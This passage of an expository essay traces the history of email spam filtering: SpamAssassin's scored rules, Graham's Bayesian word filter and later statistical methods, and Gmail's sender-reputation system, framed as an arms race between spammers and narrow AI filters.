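# The Email Spam Filtering Arms Race as a Case of Adversarial Narrow AI

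## Email spam and the filters built against it

Email spam is email sent in bulk to people who did not ask for it. Much of it advertises products such as medicines or loans. Some of it is phishing, in which the sender impersonates a bank, an employer or someone else the recipient trusts to steal passwords, money or data. A spam filter is a program that separates spam from legitimate mail, which the technical literature calls ham. Filters have done this since the late 1990s, and few other automated systems have faced deliberate attack for so long. Senders test the filters and rewrite messages to get past them.

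Whether an email is spam depends on more than its wording. *Spam*, Brunton's 2013 history, describes the trouble two researchers, Cormack and Lynam, had in telling spam from legitimate email. They counted email as spam if it was unsolicited and unwanted, and came from an indiscriminate sender who had no existing connection with the recipient. They then sorted the internal mail of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose messages US regulators had published. They marked many stock tips, betting-pool notices and religious mailings as spam, but later suspected that they had been wrong. A stock tip from a colleague can contain the same words as one from a stranger. Gmail left the decision to its users. Hearn (2014), who had worked on Gmail's abuse team for about four and a half years, gives the service's working definition in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* as "whatever our users say spam is".

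Spam pays because an extra message costs almost nothing to send. A campaign makes money whenever

(chance that a message leads to a sale) × (profit per sale) > (cost of sending one message).

Posting a million paper advertisements costs at least $250,000, so a merchant who earns $100 on each sale needs 2,500 buyers to break even. A merchant who advertises by email needs far fewer. In 2008 researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that sent spam, and tracked almost 350 million of its pharmacy advertisements. Only 28 recipients tried to buy, about one for every 12 million messages. The researchers still estimated that the whole network took in around $7,000 a day from this one campaign. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and their merchants take in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam costs American firms and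 consumers alone almost $20 billion a year. Sending email costs so little that a spammer who loses nine messages in ten to a filter can send ten times as many, so blocking most spam does not end it.

### From sender to inbox

An email passes through several machines, and defenders can stop it at more than one of them. The sender's mail server looks up which server accepts mail for the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) and connects to it. The receiving server has the connecting machine's internet address before it receives the message, which includes a From line that the sender can easily forge.

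Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* describes how the company filters mail for organisations that use its email service. Microsoft first checks the sender's reputation, a running score based on earlier mail from the same source, and rejects most spam at this point. It next scans for malware and applies any rules the customer's administrators have written, then examines the content for signs of spam and phishing. Suspect messages go to the junk folder or into quarantine. Microsoft can also remove a delivered message from the inbox if it later identifies it as spam.

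The provider that hosts a spammer's account can also close it, which Hearn regards as a basic tool for fighting spam. The company that hosts the web page behind a spammer's link can take the page down. Google connected its spam filter to its hosting services so that this happened automatically.

### The two errors

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter treats as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that reaches the inbox. A false positive can do much more harm. People can delete spam from their inbox in a second, but someone whose filter has discarded a job offer may never learn that it existed, and the employer has no reason to send it again. In *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, a page of test results on jmason.ie, Justin Mason, who created the widely used filter SpamAssassin, called a false positive "a much more serious error" for most people.

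In its service targets, Microsoft commits to catching more than 99% of spam and keeping false positives below 1 in 250,000. Taken at face value, the maximum rate for missed spam is 2,500 times the maximum rate for false positives.

Most filters compute a spam score for each message and compare it with a threshold. A higher threshold blocks less legitimate mail but lets more spam through. Because losing legitimate mail is so harmful, operators usually set the threshold high enough that the filter blocks only messages that are almost certainly spam. This helps spammers, who only need to get a message's score below the threshold, even if the message still looks suspicious.

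### Rules written by hand

The earliest filters relied on lists of suspicious words. According to MCPmag's 2003 article *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, these products looked for words like "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe" on the theory that only spam contained them. But legitimate email contains them too, since a pharmaceutical company may write about Viagra and a newsletter may tell its readers how to unsubscribe. Spammers also switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

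A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes many strings, so it can match text that a word list would miss. One example in the SpamAssassin manual matches any From address that has digits, then letters, then digits again before the @ sign. It would catch 4sale22@example.com, which looks like a throwaway address, but also 90sfan88@example.com, which could belong to a legitimate sender.

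Scored rules let a filter combine pieces of weak evidence, none of which should be enough to condemn a message by itself. After using an older script, filter.plx, for several years, Mason rewrote it from scratch as SpamAssassin. The SpamAssassin project dates its first public code to 20 April 2001. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, every rule carries a number of points, the program adds up the points of all the rules that match, and a message counts as spam if its total reaches the threshold, which is 5 by default.

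In a SpamAssassin score file from 2013, the rule for a "Dear friend" greeting adds 2.683 points and the rule for a money-back offer adds 2.910 when the installation uses only written rules. A message that triggers just one of these rules passes, but one that triggers both scores 5.593 and is marked as spam. A promise that something is 100 percent guaranteed would add another 2.699. If the administrator also turns on SpamAssassin's learned word filter and online checks, the greeting and the money-back offer total only 3.809 points, and the message needs points from another test to be marked as spam.

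People write these rules, but SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that a perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, sets most of the points to keep both errors low. The developers tuned the 2013 scores to give roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages, a hundred times the rate Microsoft's target now allows. The manual therefore describes the default threshold as "quite aggressive", suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider, and advises against deleting anything that scores below 15.

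Scoring reduces the problems with hand-written rules but does not eliminate them. Gmail's engineers once used a pattern that made mail disappear for an Italian woman whom Hearn names as Olivia Gradina, because the end of her first name and the start of her surname spell "via gra". The pattern evidently allowed for a gap inside the word, which was necessary to catch spammers who put one there on purpose. Loosening a pattern to catch disguised spellings that a strict one would miss also makes it more likely to block legitimate mail.

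Spammers can also disguise a word in a nearly unlimited number of ways. If each of the six letters in "Viagra" had ten recognisable stand-ins, such as "1" or "!" for "i", the word would have a million spellings, even without added dots or spaces. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* reports a fuller count of 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 by Rob Cockerham, who made a joke web page on the subject. A spammer's program can pick a new spelling for every message, while a person has to write and test each new rule. The score file still lists rules whose names refer to "L0AN", "C0MPANY" and "P1LL", each with a zero or a one in place of a letter. All of them have a score of 0, which switches them off, probably because spammers had moved on to other spellings.

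Published rules are also easier to evade, because anyone can download SpamAssassin, run a draft through it and reword the draft until the score drops below 5. Large providers therefore keep many of their tests secret. Gmail started with SpamAssassin, soon judged it inadequate and built its own filter, which used patterns only as a last resort.

### The contest in outline

- 1997–1998: Administrators ran rule scripts such as filter.plx, and researchers at Microsoft began to train filters on sorted mail. Spam made up about 10% of email in 1998.
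- 2001: Mason released SpamAssassin.
- 2002: In August the programmer Paul Graham published "A Plan for Spam", which popularised Bayesian filters, programs that learn from sorted mail how strongly each word points to spam.
- 2003–2004: The United States passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which had little effect on spammers who were abroad or hard to trace. Mail companies introduced technical checks that a message really comes from the domain it names.
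- 2006–2007: Gmail's filter scored sending domains by their past mail. Spammers used botnets to get round blocklists (shared lists of known spam sources) and put their text into pictures. Spam reached as much as 80% of email.
- 2010–2014: Older methods stopped paying at Gmail, by Hearn's account, and some spammers took to breaking into accounts and writing to the owners' contacts. By 2014 Hearn thought it "not implausible" that Gmail had won, at least for the time being.
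- 2025: Spammers filled in Google Forms and OpenAI account invitations with their own text, so that these companies' servers sent the spam for them.

Spam made up 44.99% of all email worldwide in 2025, according to *Spam and phishing in 2025*, an annual report from the security company Kaspersky. That was 2.28 percentage points less than in 2024, although the share rose to 52.87% in November. The drop from 80% is hard to interpret because the figures come from different organisations, and Kaspersky (2026) includes scams, phishing and malware in its count. A smaller share of a much larger total can also mean more spam. All these figures measure what spammers send, which is a poor guide to what people see. In 2007 a large service such as Microsoft's Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages a day, but only a small fraction of spam reached an inbox.

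### What let the defenders keep up?

A learned spam filter is narrow AI, a system that can do only the task it was built for, in this case sorting email. General reasoning here means working out what an unfamiliar message is meant to achieve without training on similar ones. For example, in a scam that Kaspersky first noticed in 2025, an email says that the rent is overdue and that the landlord's bank details have changed. A tenant who has never heard of the trick can still wonder who gains from the new account number, but a filter trained only on earlier spam may detect nothing wrong with the message.

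Email has stayed usable even though spammers have always had general reasoning and filters had none for most of this history. There are four proposed explanations. The first is that a filter can learn to recognize spam by its words and keep learning as spammers change them. The second is that the sender's reputation matters more than the wording, because spammers can change their wording for free but have to pay for new addresses and domains. The third credits people, chiefly the engineers who redesigned the filters and the users who reported the spam that got through. The fourth is that no narrow filter can keep up for good, so filters would have to become intelligent and understand messages much as their readers do.

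## The view that a filter can learn spam from its words

Spammers can change their address, their server and the spelling of every word, but they still have to deliver a message to a reader. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) called the message the spammers' "Achilles heel" and based his case for learning filters on it. He argued that spammers had found a way past every other barrier, but would have no way around software that could recognise the message itself.

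A hired assistant could easily pick the spam out of someone's mail, so the messages must contain evidence that distinguishes it. Graham asked how much of that job a program could do "short of AI", and concluded that counting words would do nearly all of it. He had first spent six months writing rules. A test for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. Counting words also turned up clues that a rule writer would probably miss. The token "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, indicated spam as strongly as any pornographic word, while "describe" never occurred in 4,000 spam messages.

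### The filters of 1998

Graham did not invent the method; two groups had presented similar filters at a workshop in 1998. In an interview with ;login: (2004), a magazine for system administrators, he said he had only found a variant that worked well and was easy to program.

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, mainly at Microsoft, described each message by yes-or-no features in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). Most features recorded whether a certain word was present. They added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other clues, such as whether the message arrived at night or came from a .edu address, which junk mail almost never did. They kept the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate mail and combined them with a naive Bayes classifier, called "naive" because it treats the features as independent of one another. To limit false positives,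 the filter marked a message as junk only if the calculated probability that it was junk was above 99.9%.

On mail from users' saved folders, a filter using words alone caught 94.3% of the junk but misfiled 6.6% of the legitimate messages. With the extra clues, it caught 98.3% and misfiled nothing. Saved folders make an easy test, though, because people delete many legitimate messages after reading them. The researchers therefore trained the filter on one user's mail from the past year and ran it on everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was junk that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories.

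Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented the other filter, SpamCop, which caught 92% of spam and misfiled 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, thought results like these explained why nobody had taken the idea up, since few people will use a filter that loses more than one good message in a hundred. He did not rerun their experiment, but he listed the differences that probably made his own filter so much better:

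- Pantel and Lin trained on very little mail, 160 spam messages and 466 legitimate ones.
- They ignored the headers, the lines above a message that record its sender, its route and the software that sent it. Graham thought this mattered most.
- They cut words down to their stems, so that "mailing" and "mailed" both became "mail".
- They used every word in a message, which let a long, chatty spam dilute its own sales talk.
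- They did nothing to bias the filter against false positives.

This account fits the Microsoft filter less well. Sahami and colleagues used some information about the sender, set a strict threshold and trained on more mail, but their filter still missed one junk message in five. They kept only 500 features, which may have discarded much rare but telling evidence, whereas Graham's first filter recognised about 23,000 tokens.

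### How Graham's filter scores a message

The filter starts from two collections of mail, one of spam and one of ham. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each. A program splits the full text of every message, including headers and HTML code, into tokens. Letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs can be part of a token, and any other character ends it. The program skips tokens that consist only of digits.

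It then counts how often each token occurs in the spam and how often in the ham, and turns the two counts into a probability:

p = (spam count ÷ spam messages) / (spam count ÷ spam messages + 2 × ham count ÷ ham messages)

Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, gave the example of "cash" occurring in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. The word's spam probability would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or .971, but Graham's formula doubles the legitimate count, which lowers the probability to .943. Graham arrived at the doubling by trial and error, to avoid false positives. With it, a word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail gets .33 instead of .5, so it counts as mild evidence that the message is legitimate.

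The program keeps each token's probability between .01 and .99, and calculates one only if the token's spam count plus twice its ham count is at least five. Unseen words get .4, slightly on the innocent side, because "spam words tend to be all too familiar".

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from .5 in either direction. It combines them like this:

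P = (p1 × p2 × … × p15) / (p1 × p2 × … × p15 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p15))

A message counts as spam if P is above .9. If a message has only three telling tokens, with probabilities of .95, .90 and .90, their product is .7695. The product of the remainders, .05 × .10 × .10, is .0005. The formula gives .7695 / .7700, or about .999, so three fairly strong clues together give near certainty. This is because the formula in effect multiplies the tokens' odds in favour of spam, which are 19 to 1, 9 to 1 and 9 to 1, giving 1,539 to 1.

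Tokens that suggest a message is innocent lower the odds of spam in the same way. A token at .01 divides the odds by 99, so one such token would lower the example's probability to .94, and a second would lower it to .14. Graham wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, and no spam he had received mentioned it. He called the word "effectively a kind of password" for sending him mail.

Most messages score close to 0 or 1, but Graham described one spam that the filter barely caught. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each scored .99, while "shortest", "mandatory" and "sorry" all scored below .1. The fifteen tokens together gave the message a score of .9027.

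The formula is a simplified form of Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence. Tim Peters, a developer of the open-source filter SpamBayes, worked out what Graham had left out. For two words X and Y, and assuming that they occur independently, the full rule is

P(spam, given X and Y) = A / (A + B), where
A = P(spam, given X) × P(spam, given Y) ÷ P(spam)
B = P(ham, given X) × P(ham, given Y) ÷ P(ham).

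Graham's version drops the two divisions, which changes the result unless exactly half of all mail is spam. Peters (2002) suggested that the doubling might make up for an inbox with twice as much ham as spam. Graham later explained that he had ignored the overall share of spam because it changed from hour to hour in his own mail.

### Results from one person's mail

Graham reported in August 2002 that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. But he had tested it on only about 4,000 legitimate messages. A filter that wrongly blocked one in 2,000 on average would have had about a one-in-seven chance of blocking none of those 4,000.

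Graham's filter did later produce false positives. In the month from 10 December 2002, he received about 1,750 spam messages. The filter missed 4 of them and blocked 3 legitimate messages. This brought his total to 5 false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%. That is roughly 160 times the maximum rate in Microsoft's present service targets, but Graham thought the sample was too small to trust and expected to fix some of the causes.

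An improvement to the filter's tokens also caused an error. The first filter gave "free" a spam probability of .7602 wherever it appeared. The new one kept capital letters and marked words from the subject line, so "FREE" in a subject line had a probability of .9999 and "free" in the body only .6546. But the new filter blocked an email from Egypt that was written entirely in capitals, because its words matched the capitalised words in Nigerian scam messages.

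Graham's mail was also unusually easy to sort because it contained far more programming terms than most people's, and spam rarely contains them. Spam that did contain them was harder to catch. One message advertising a web hosting service got through because it included "perl", "python" and "morris", the surname of a friend. He also had trouble with offers of contract programming from Bulgaria. In January 2003 he acknowledged that spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters, so his figures measured how well the method worked on spam written to evade other kinds of filters.

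### Better ways to weigh the words

Graham's formula handles rare words badly. The token "dalco" had occurred 3 times in his spam and never in his ham, while a token from a spammer's web address had occurred 1,223 times. Both got .99. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, solved this by mixing each word's record with a prior guess:

f = (s × x + n × p) / (s + n)

Here p is the word's spam probability calculated from the counts, n is the number of messages that contained it, x is the guess for a word with no record, and s sets how much weight that guess gets. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. If each occurrence came in a separate message, "dalco" would get (0.5 + 3) / 4, or 0.875, and the web address would get 0.9996.

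The other weakness was overconfidence. A message that contains "sex" is more likely to contain "porn" too, so a formula that multiplies the words' probabilities as if they were independent counts much of the same evidence twice. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, Graham's scheme gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including a significant number that it got wrong.

Robinson replaced the formula with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for combining the results of separate tests. It starts from the assumption that the message is a random collection of words and measures how surprising its words would then be. The program does this twice:

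H = the chance that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom exceeds −2 ln(f1 × f2 × … × fn)
S = the same, with 1 − f in place of each f
I = (1 + H − S) / 2

In these formulas n is the number of words, and chi-square is a standard distribution with published tables. H falls towards 0 when a message has many words typical of ham, and S falls towards 0 when it has many words typical of spam. The final score, I, is near 1 for spam and near 0 for ham. The message with tokens at .95, .90 and .90 scores about .989, close to its earlier score. The two methods differ more on a message with five words at .99 and four at .01. In Graham's formula, the four words at .01 cancel four of those at .99, and the remaining word gives a score of .99. In Robinson's version, H and S are both close to 0, so the score is .50.

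SpamBayes labelled such messages "unsure" and left the user to judge them. Robinson's example was a spam that somebody forwards to a friend, the kind of message that the Microsoft filter had misfiled in 1998. Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, wrote that the change turned "spectacular failures" into solid unsures. This matters for false positives because a user will look at a message marked unsure but may never open the spam folder.

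Later learners dealt with overlapping words more directly. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability. Graham's formula can be written in the same way, as a sum of the logarithms of the odds. The difference lies in where the weights come from. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's own counts. Logistic regression adjusts the weights together, according to how wrong the whole prediction was. When a spam message arrives and the filter's estimate is p, every word in it gains

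(1 − p) × 0.02

and when a legitimate message arrives, every word in it loses p × 0.02. If the filter gave a spam message only an even chance, each word gains .01. If the estimate was already .99, each gains just .0002. Two words that always appear together therefore end up sharing the credit that naive Bayes would give to each in full.

Goodman and Yih compared their filter with entries to a 2005 competition at TREC, a programme for testing text software. One of the test collections was a private mailbox that they never saw. With the threshold set to allow one false positive in 1,000, their filter missed 6.6% of the spam in that mailbox. Bogofilter, one of the filters that had adopted Robinson's techniques, missed 3.9%. On the Enron mail, their filter did slightly better than the best entry, missing 1.72% against 1.78%, but they had tuned it on that collection.

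Other researchers found larger gains. *Relaxed Online SVMs* reports that support vector machines, which find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between spam and ham, beat every other single method on the TREC collections from 2005 and 2006. Training them took a lot of computation, so the paper proposes a version for large mail systems that needs less. *Partitioned Logistic Regression for Spam Filtering* (2008) says logistic regression is often more accurate than naive Bayes, and proposes a hybrid that trains separate models on separate groups of features and combines their predictions.

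These methods weigh the evidence in a message better, but the message must still contain some. A better learner also picks up any difference between the spam and the legitimate mail it is trained on, even one unrelated to spam. Several SpamBayes users trained the program on new spam and old legitimate mail, and it quickly learned to treat messages dated 2001 as legitimate.

### Why Graham expected learning to hold

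Graham proposed retraining the filter to catch spammers who changed their wording. Each user would have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and the filter would update its counts from the deleted mail. A disguised word would soon become stronger evidence of spam than the original. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reports that by August 2003 his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" .9998, because a legitimate writer might mention the drug but would not spell it that way.

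Graham argued that a misspelling helps only the first spammer to use it, and that the odds of being first are low. That seems too hopeful, because the filter would treat each newly generated spelling as an unseen word and give it a spam probability of .4. But spammers cannot disguise the headers and the link as freely, and Graham thought a filter could catch most of the spam of the time from the headers alone.

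Graham meant personal word lists to stop spammers from testing their drafts in advance, as they could with SpamAssassin. A company called Assurance Systems offered to run that test for them. If every user's filter had different probabilities, a spammer would have no copy to test against and would have to send a new mailing to try each change. Graham also argued that spammers could not simply add innocent words, because the most innocent ones are the names of a person's friends and the terms of their work, which differ for everyone. Researchers later tested that claim in experiments.

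The remaining option was to rewrite the pitch in ordinary language. Graham doubted that a mortgage spammer could avoid "refinance" (.9612), "lenders" (.9862) or "mortgage" (.9995), and any substitutes would have to be ones that other mortgage spammers hadn't already used. Software could misspell words or insert random ones, but it couldn't rewrite a message in less suspicious language. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. Each spammer would have to write the new message by hand, and its blander language would sell less.

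Graham hoped filters would make spam unprofitable. A filter that catches 99.5% of spam cuts spammers' revenue by a factor of 200. One spammer charged $22,000 to send a message to 250 million addresses. If filters reduced responses a hundredfold, the same mailing would be worth $220.

Graham himself saw a weakness in this plan. He suspected that the people who respond to spam, as few as 15 in a million, were also the least likely to train a filter. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to ship filters with starting values learned from all their users' mail. But everyone would start with the same filter, which spammers could test against, and the people most likely to respond to spam would have the least personal protection.

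Graham expected the surviving spam to be a few neutral words and a link, something like "Check out this site." The link would have to lead to a new domain, since the filter would soon learn an old one. By August 2003 he was receiving such messages regularly. His filter still caught over 99.7% of all spam, but most of what it missed was of this kind. He took this as a sign of progress, because the sales pitch had moved from the email to a web page, and every extra click loses customers.

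He proposed two answers. A program could follow the link and filter the page, or filters could judge the link by its reputation, using a shared list of domains advertised in spam. In December 2002 he predicted that filtering would ultimately depend on links and headers. A word-counting filter can treat both as tokens, but they identify the sender more than the content of the message, so he was giving up much of the claim that spammers can be recognized by the message itself.

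### Bowers's objection

Jeremy Bowers, who had built Bayesian filters, expected them to work at first and then fail. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* (November 2002), Bowers objected that "we're not fighting spam, we're fighting spammers". Bowers predicted that spammers would train their own filters on the many examples of email available online, then rewrite each message until it passed. A message that passed would, by definition, have no obvious signs of spam. The recipient would have to read it to recognize it as spam, and other automatic filters would probably miss it too, because they look for the same kinds of signs.

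Bowers's sample of future spam was a reply about "the proposal" that recommended information on a website. It is nearly the message Graham predicted, but Bowers thought it would damage the filter even when users reported it. Their reports would train the filter to treat phrases such as "I think you should consider" as signs of spam, although these phrases are common in legitimate mail. Following the link would not help for long, since spammers could disguise the web page in the same way.

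Several readers replied that a message tuned to one person's filter would fail against another's. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, Bowers answered that individual filters have far more in common than people suppose. Most of the words in any email belong to a core of ordinary English that every filter learns to treat as neutral. Personal words add little to this core, and they mainly rescue legitimate messages that would otherwise look suspicious. They don't raise the score of a bland spam. A filter could catch such a message only by becoming more sensitive, which would also block more legitimate mail. Bowers guessed that a message written to pass an average filter would pass at least 80% to 90% of individual ones.

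He also sketched a tool for writing such messages. It would average a filter over many thousands of ordinary emails, then suggest to the spammer, word by word, the continuation most typical of legitimate mail. He estimated that he could build it in about three weeks.

Graham's own arithmetic supports Bowers on the central point. A message can get through without a password like "Lisp" if it avoids incriminating words, because fifteen unseen words at .4 combine to a score of .002. Personal word lists stop spammers from using innocent words to offset a bad score, but they don't stop a message that never had a bad score. Graham admitted that spam with clean headers and a fresh link contained nothing for a filter to detect.

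The evidence for personal filters is also inconclusive. Peters (2003), in *OT: spam filtering idea*, reported that a filter trained for a varied group of users was much less effective than one trained for a narrow group. On a single programming mailing list, with 20,000 legitimate messages and 14,000 spam, the errors were too few to measure reliably. This shows that a filter gains from knowing its users' mail, but not how often a message designed to pass an average filter would fail against a personal one. Bowers's figure of 80% to 90% was also a guess.

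Peters agreed that spam statistically indistinguishable from ham would beat the filters, but doubted that anyone would profit from it. Spammers used capitals and bright colours because these brought in more responses, and a message that sounded like the reader's grandmother might not earn back even the small cost of sending it. Such spam was rare at the time. The developer of another filter, SpamSieve, wrote in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand?* (2002) that he had needed to read and understand only about two of the last hundred thousand spam messages he received to be sure they were spam.

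Bowers had predicted, as a test of his view, that the filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment. In *Bayesian Filters*, a post from around January 2004, he conceded that they were still working after six months and that he had been wrong about the speed, but he kept his argument. He thought the filters had survived because he had overestimated the spammers. They were still adding random words, which he had never expected to work, and nobody seemed to have tried the attack he described. In a comment on Slashdot's *Filter-foiling Gibberish Becoming A Spam Staple* (2004), he warned that some words count as ham for everybody and that a spammer would sooner or later work out how to use them.

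## The view that the sender's reputation decides

Graham had predicted that filtering would come to depend on links and headers. Gmail's engineers built their filter around that kind of evidence, mainly to make every spam campaign more expensive. Such a filter forces spammers to keep replacing their addresses, domains and email accounts, whatever their messages contain.

This partly answers Bowers, who had warned about spam with no suspicious words. Such a message still has to come from some machine, and its link has to lead somewhere. Once enough recipients have reported it, the filter can block the machine and the link without examining the wording. The first recipients still get the message, so much depends on how quickly the filter reacts.

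### Blocklists and botnets

The oldest kind of sender reputation is the blocklist. When a machine at the address 192.0.2.10 connects, the receiving server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the name of the list and looks up the result, for example 10.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org, as if it were a website's name. An answer such as 127.0.0.2 means the address is on the list, and an error means it is not.

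Operators of these lists find spammers partly with spamtraps, working email addresses that they never give to anyone, so only a sender who mails addresses blindly is likely to write to one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *HADES Attack*, studied 190 million rejection notices that a large Chinese email company had received over 15 months. They found blocklists in use at 307,244 domains, including 53 of the 100 that received the most mail. The total is probably higher, because some servers reject mail without naming the list they used. About 90% of the domains they identified relied on Spamhaus, an organisation that has published such lists since the early years of spam.

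Hearn thought blocklists worked better than text patterns because they destroyed something the spammer had paid for. They also caused bitter disputes, because many companies that sent bulk mail did not think they were spamming, and the people who ran the lists had become "judge, jury and executioner" over other people's email.

Some spammers responded by buying enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was listed, since most lists were updated only hourly. Others rented botnets, which gave them thousands of addresses at once. At least one botnet operator charged $3 per computer per month. Defenders then mapped the ranges of addresses that internet providers assign to homes. A home computer normally sends mail through its provider's server, so other servers can refuse direct deliveries from the whole range without waiting for a particular machine to send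 spam. Botnets sent enormous amounts of spam, but Hearn called it the easiest kind to filter and spent very little of his time on it.

### A score for every domain

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) described how Gmail judged senders by domain instead of IP address. Domains are harder to obtain and change hands less often, and a single IP address can carry mail for many organisations.

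Gmail first had to work out which domain had really sent a message. It used two checks, SPF and DomainKeys, but few domains supported them in 2006. For other domains, Gmail guessed whether the sending machine was likely to send their mail. In *Gmail's spam filtering*, a summary of Taylor's paper, Metro (2007) reports that these methods identified the sender of 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam. Metro was puzzled that Taylor did not explain what happened to the rest.

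Gmail gave each identified domain a score from 0 to 100, which estimated the percentage of its mail that was legitimate. The evidence came from users who clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam" and from the filter's verdicts on earlier messages. Users' clicks counted for much more, so they could correct the filter's mistakes. Most of the evidence in a sender's favour came from people who read a message and did not report it.

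In Metro's summary, mail from domains that scored below about 5 went to the spam folder, and mail from domains that scored above about 80 went to the inbox. Only mail from domains in between went on to a statistical filter, the method Graham had wanted to use on everything.

Few domains were doubtful. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's finding that spam domains clustered around zero and good ones between 90 and 100. Many of those in between belonged to legitimate bulk senders with careless habits. The auction site eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically. Buchheit, who created Gmail, used this result to argue against a plan by five large American internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, since a careful sender could earn the same treatment for free.

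The scores were moving averages, which means that recent mail counted for more than old mail. Singaraju and Kang (2007), in *RepuScore*, a proposal for organisations to pool their reputation data, used an average of this kind:

new score = a × old score + (1 − a) × percentage of good mail in the latest period

The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. The numbers in this example are invented and are not Gmail's. Suppose a is 0.8, and a spammer takes over a domain with a score of 95 and sends nothing but spam. After one period the score is 0.8 × 95, or 76, which is low enough for the content filter to start checking the mail. After two periods it is 60.8, and after fourteen it is below 5. If a were 0.5, the score would fall below 5 after five periods.

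But a lower value of *a* penalizes legitimate senders more for a single bad period. If half of the same domain's mail counts as spam in one period, its score falls to 86 with *a* at 0.8, and its mail still goes straight to the inbox. With *a* at 0.5, the score falls to 72.5, which is too low for that.

### How one bad score spreads

Google later extended the scores from domains to other features of a message, such as the sending address and the domains in its links. A bad score could then spread from a link to an unknown address that sent it, or from an address to an unknown link in its messages.

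Another invented example shows how fast this can work. A spammer has 1,000 hijacked computers and 50 links. Each computer sends 100 messages and picks a link at random for each one. Each link appears in about 2,000 messages, sent from about 870 of the computers. Once users have reported one link often enough to ruin its score, the filter can mark down all 870 computers that sent it. Together, those computers have almost certainly sent all the other links too, so their scores fall next.

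The spammer could limit the damage by giving each link its own group of 20 computers. But Hearn noted that spammers had little precise control over the machines in a botnet. They would also have to keep the groups separate in every other feature that Gmail scored, and Gmail kept most of those secret. If they failed to vary even one, they could lose all their links and addresses at once.

### The race to update the scores

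A filter has to let through some mail from senders it has never seen to learn whether they are spammers. This gives spammers a reason to send as much as they can before their scores reflect the spam. Gmail's first system calculated its scores in large batches, which took hours. In the example of the hijacked domain, fourteen periods would last fourteen hours if the scores changed hourly, but only fourteen minutes if they changed every minute.

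Google replaced the batches with a system that updated scores continuously. It ran in data centres around the world without a central machine, and it could keep working if several of them failed. Hearn thought even a three-minute delay would let spammers get ahead of the filter.

When spam changes quickly, the filter also has fewer examples to learn from. *The War Against Spam*, an overview of Google's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes phishing campaigns against a bank's customers in which the source and the wording changed hourly. The filter had to learn from the few examples available before the next change. Many users never report anything, and some read their mail in programs that have no button for it. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a filter that counts all unreported mail as legitimate will learn to treat that spam as legitimate too. Google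 used rules of thumb to choose which unreported messages to learn from.

### The contest over links

No matter how spammers phrased an offer, buyers needed a way to reach the shop, so Hearn regarded links as a critical battleground. Spammers began with ordinary clickable links, and filters blocked every message that contained a known bad one. Spammers then broke the links up and asked readers to put them back together. Many readers could not or would not do that, and the spammers' profits fell.

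Next, spammers bought randomly named domains in bulk. They avoided expensive endings such as .com and used cheap or free ones. So much spam used .cc, for example, that the reputation of the whole ending collapsed. The companies that sell domains began to crack down, and spammers ran out of endings they could abuse.

Spammers then began linking to websites that already had a good reputation. Anyone could open a free blog on Blogspot or LiveJournal, and a filter that blocked every link to these sites would also have blocked mail from ordinary bloggers. Services that shorten web addresses had the same weakness, and all of them soon had to fight off spammers. Some spammers broke into other people's websites, but this worked less well because small sites rarely appear in legitimate mail, so they have little reputation to exploit. Google's first systems for taking down spammers' pages automatically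 were too slow, so Hearn built one that worked in real time.

The early rounds fit the economic argument well, because spammers lost buyers or money in each one. The move to blogs and link shorteners fits less well, because a blog address was free and the filter could not block the site it belonged to. Domains are also still cheap enough to throw away, and according to Spamhaus, criminals register and discard hundreds every day. Spamhaus therefore lists every new domain for 24 hours, since legitimate owners rarely use one so soon.

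### The price of an account

Spammers also needed fresh addresses to send from, and they got them from free webmail accounts. Gmail was especially useful because Buchheit had decided to leave the user's IP address out of the headers. Other companies' servers could trace a message only to Google, which was too large to block.

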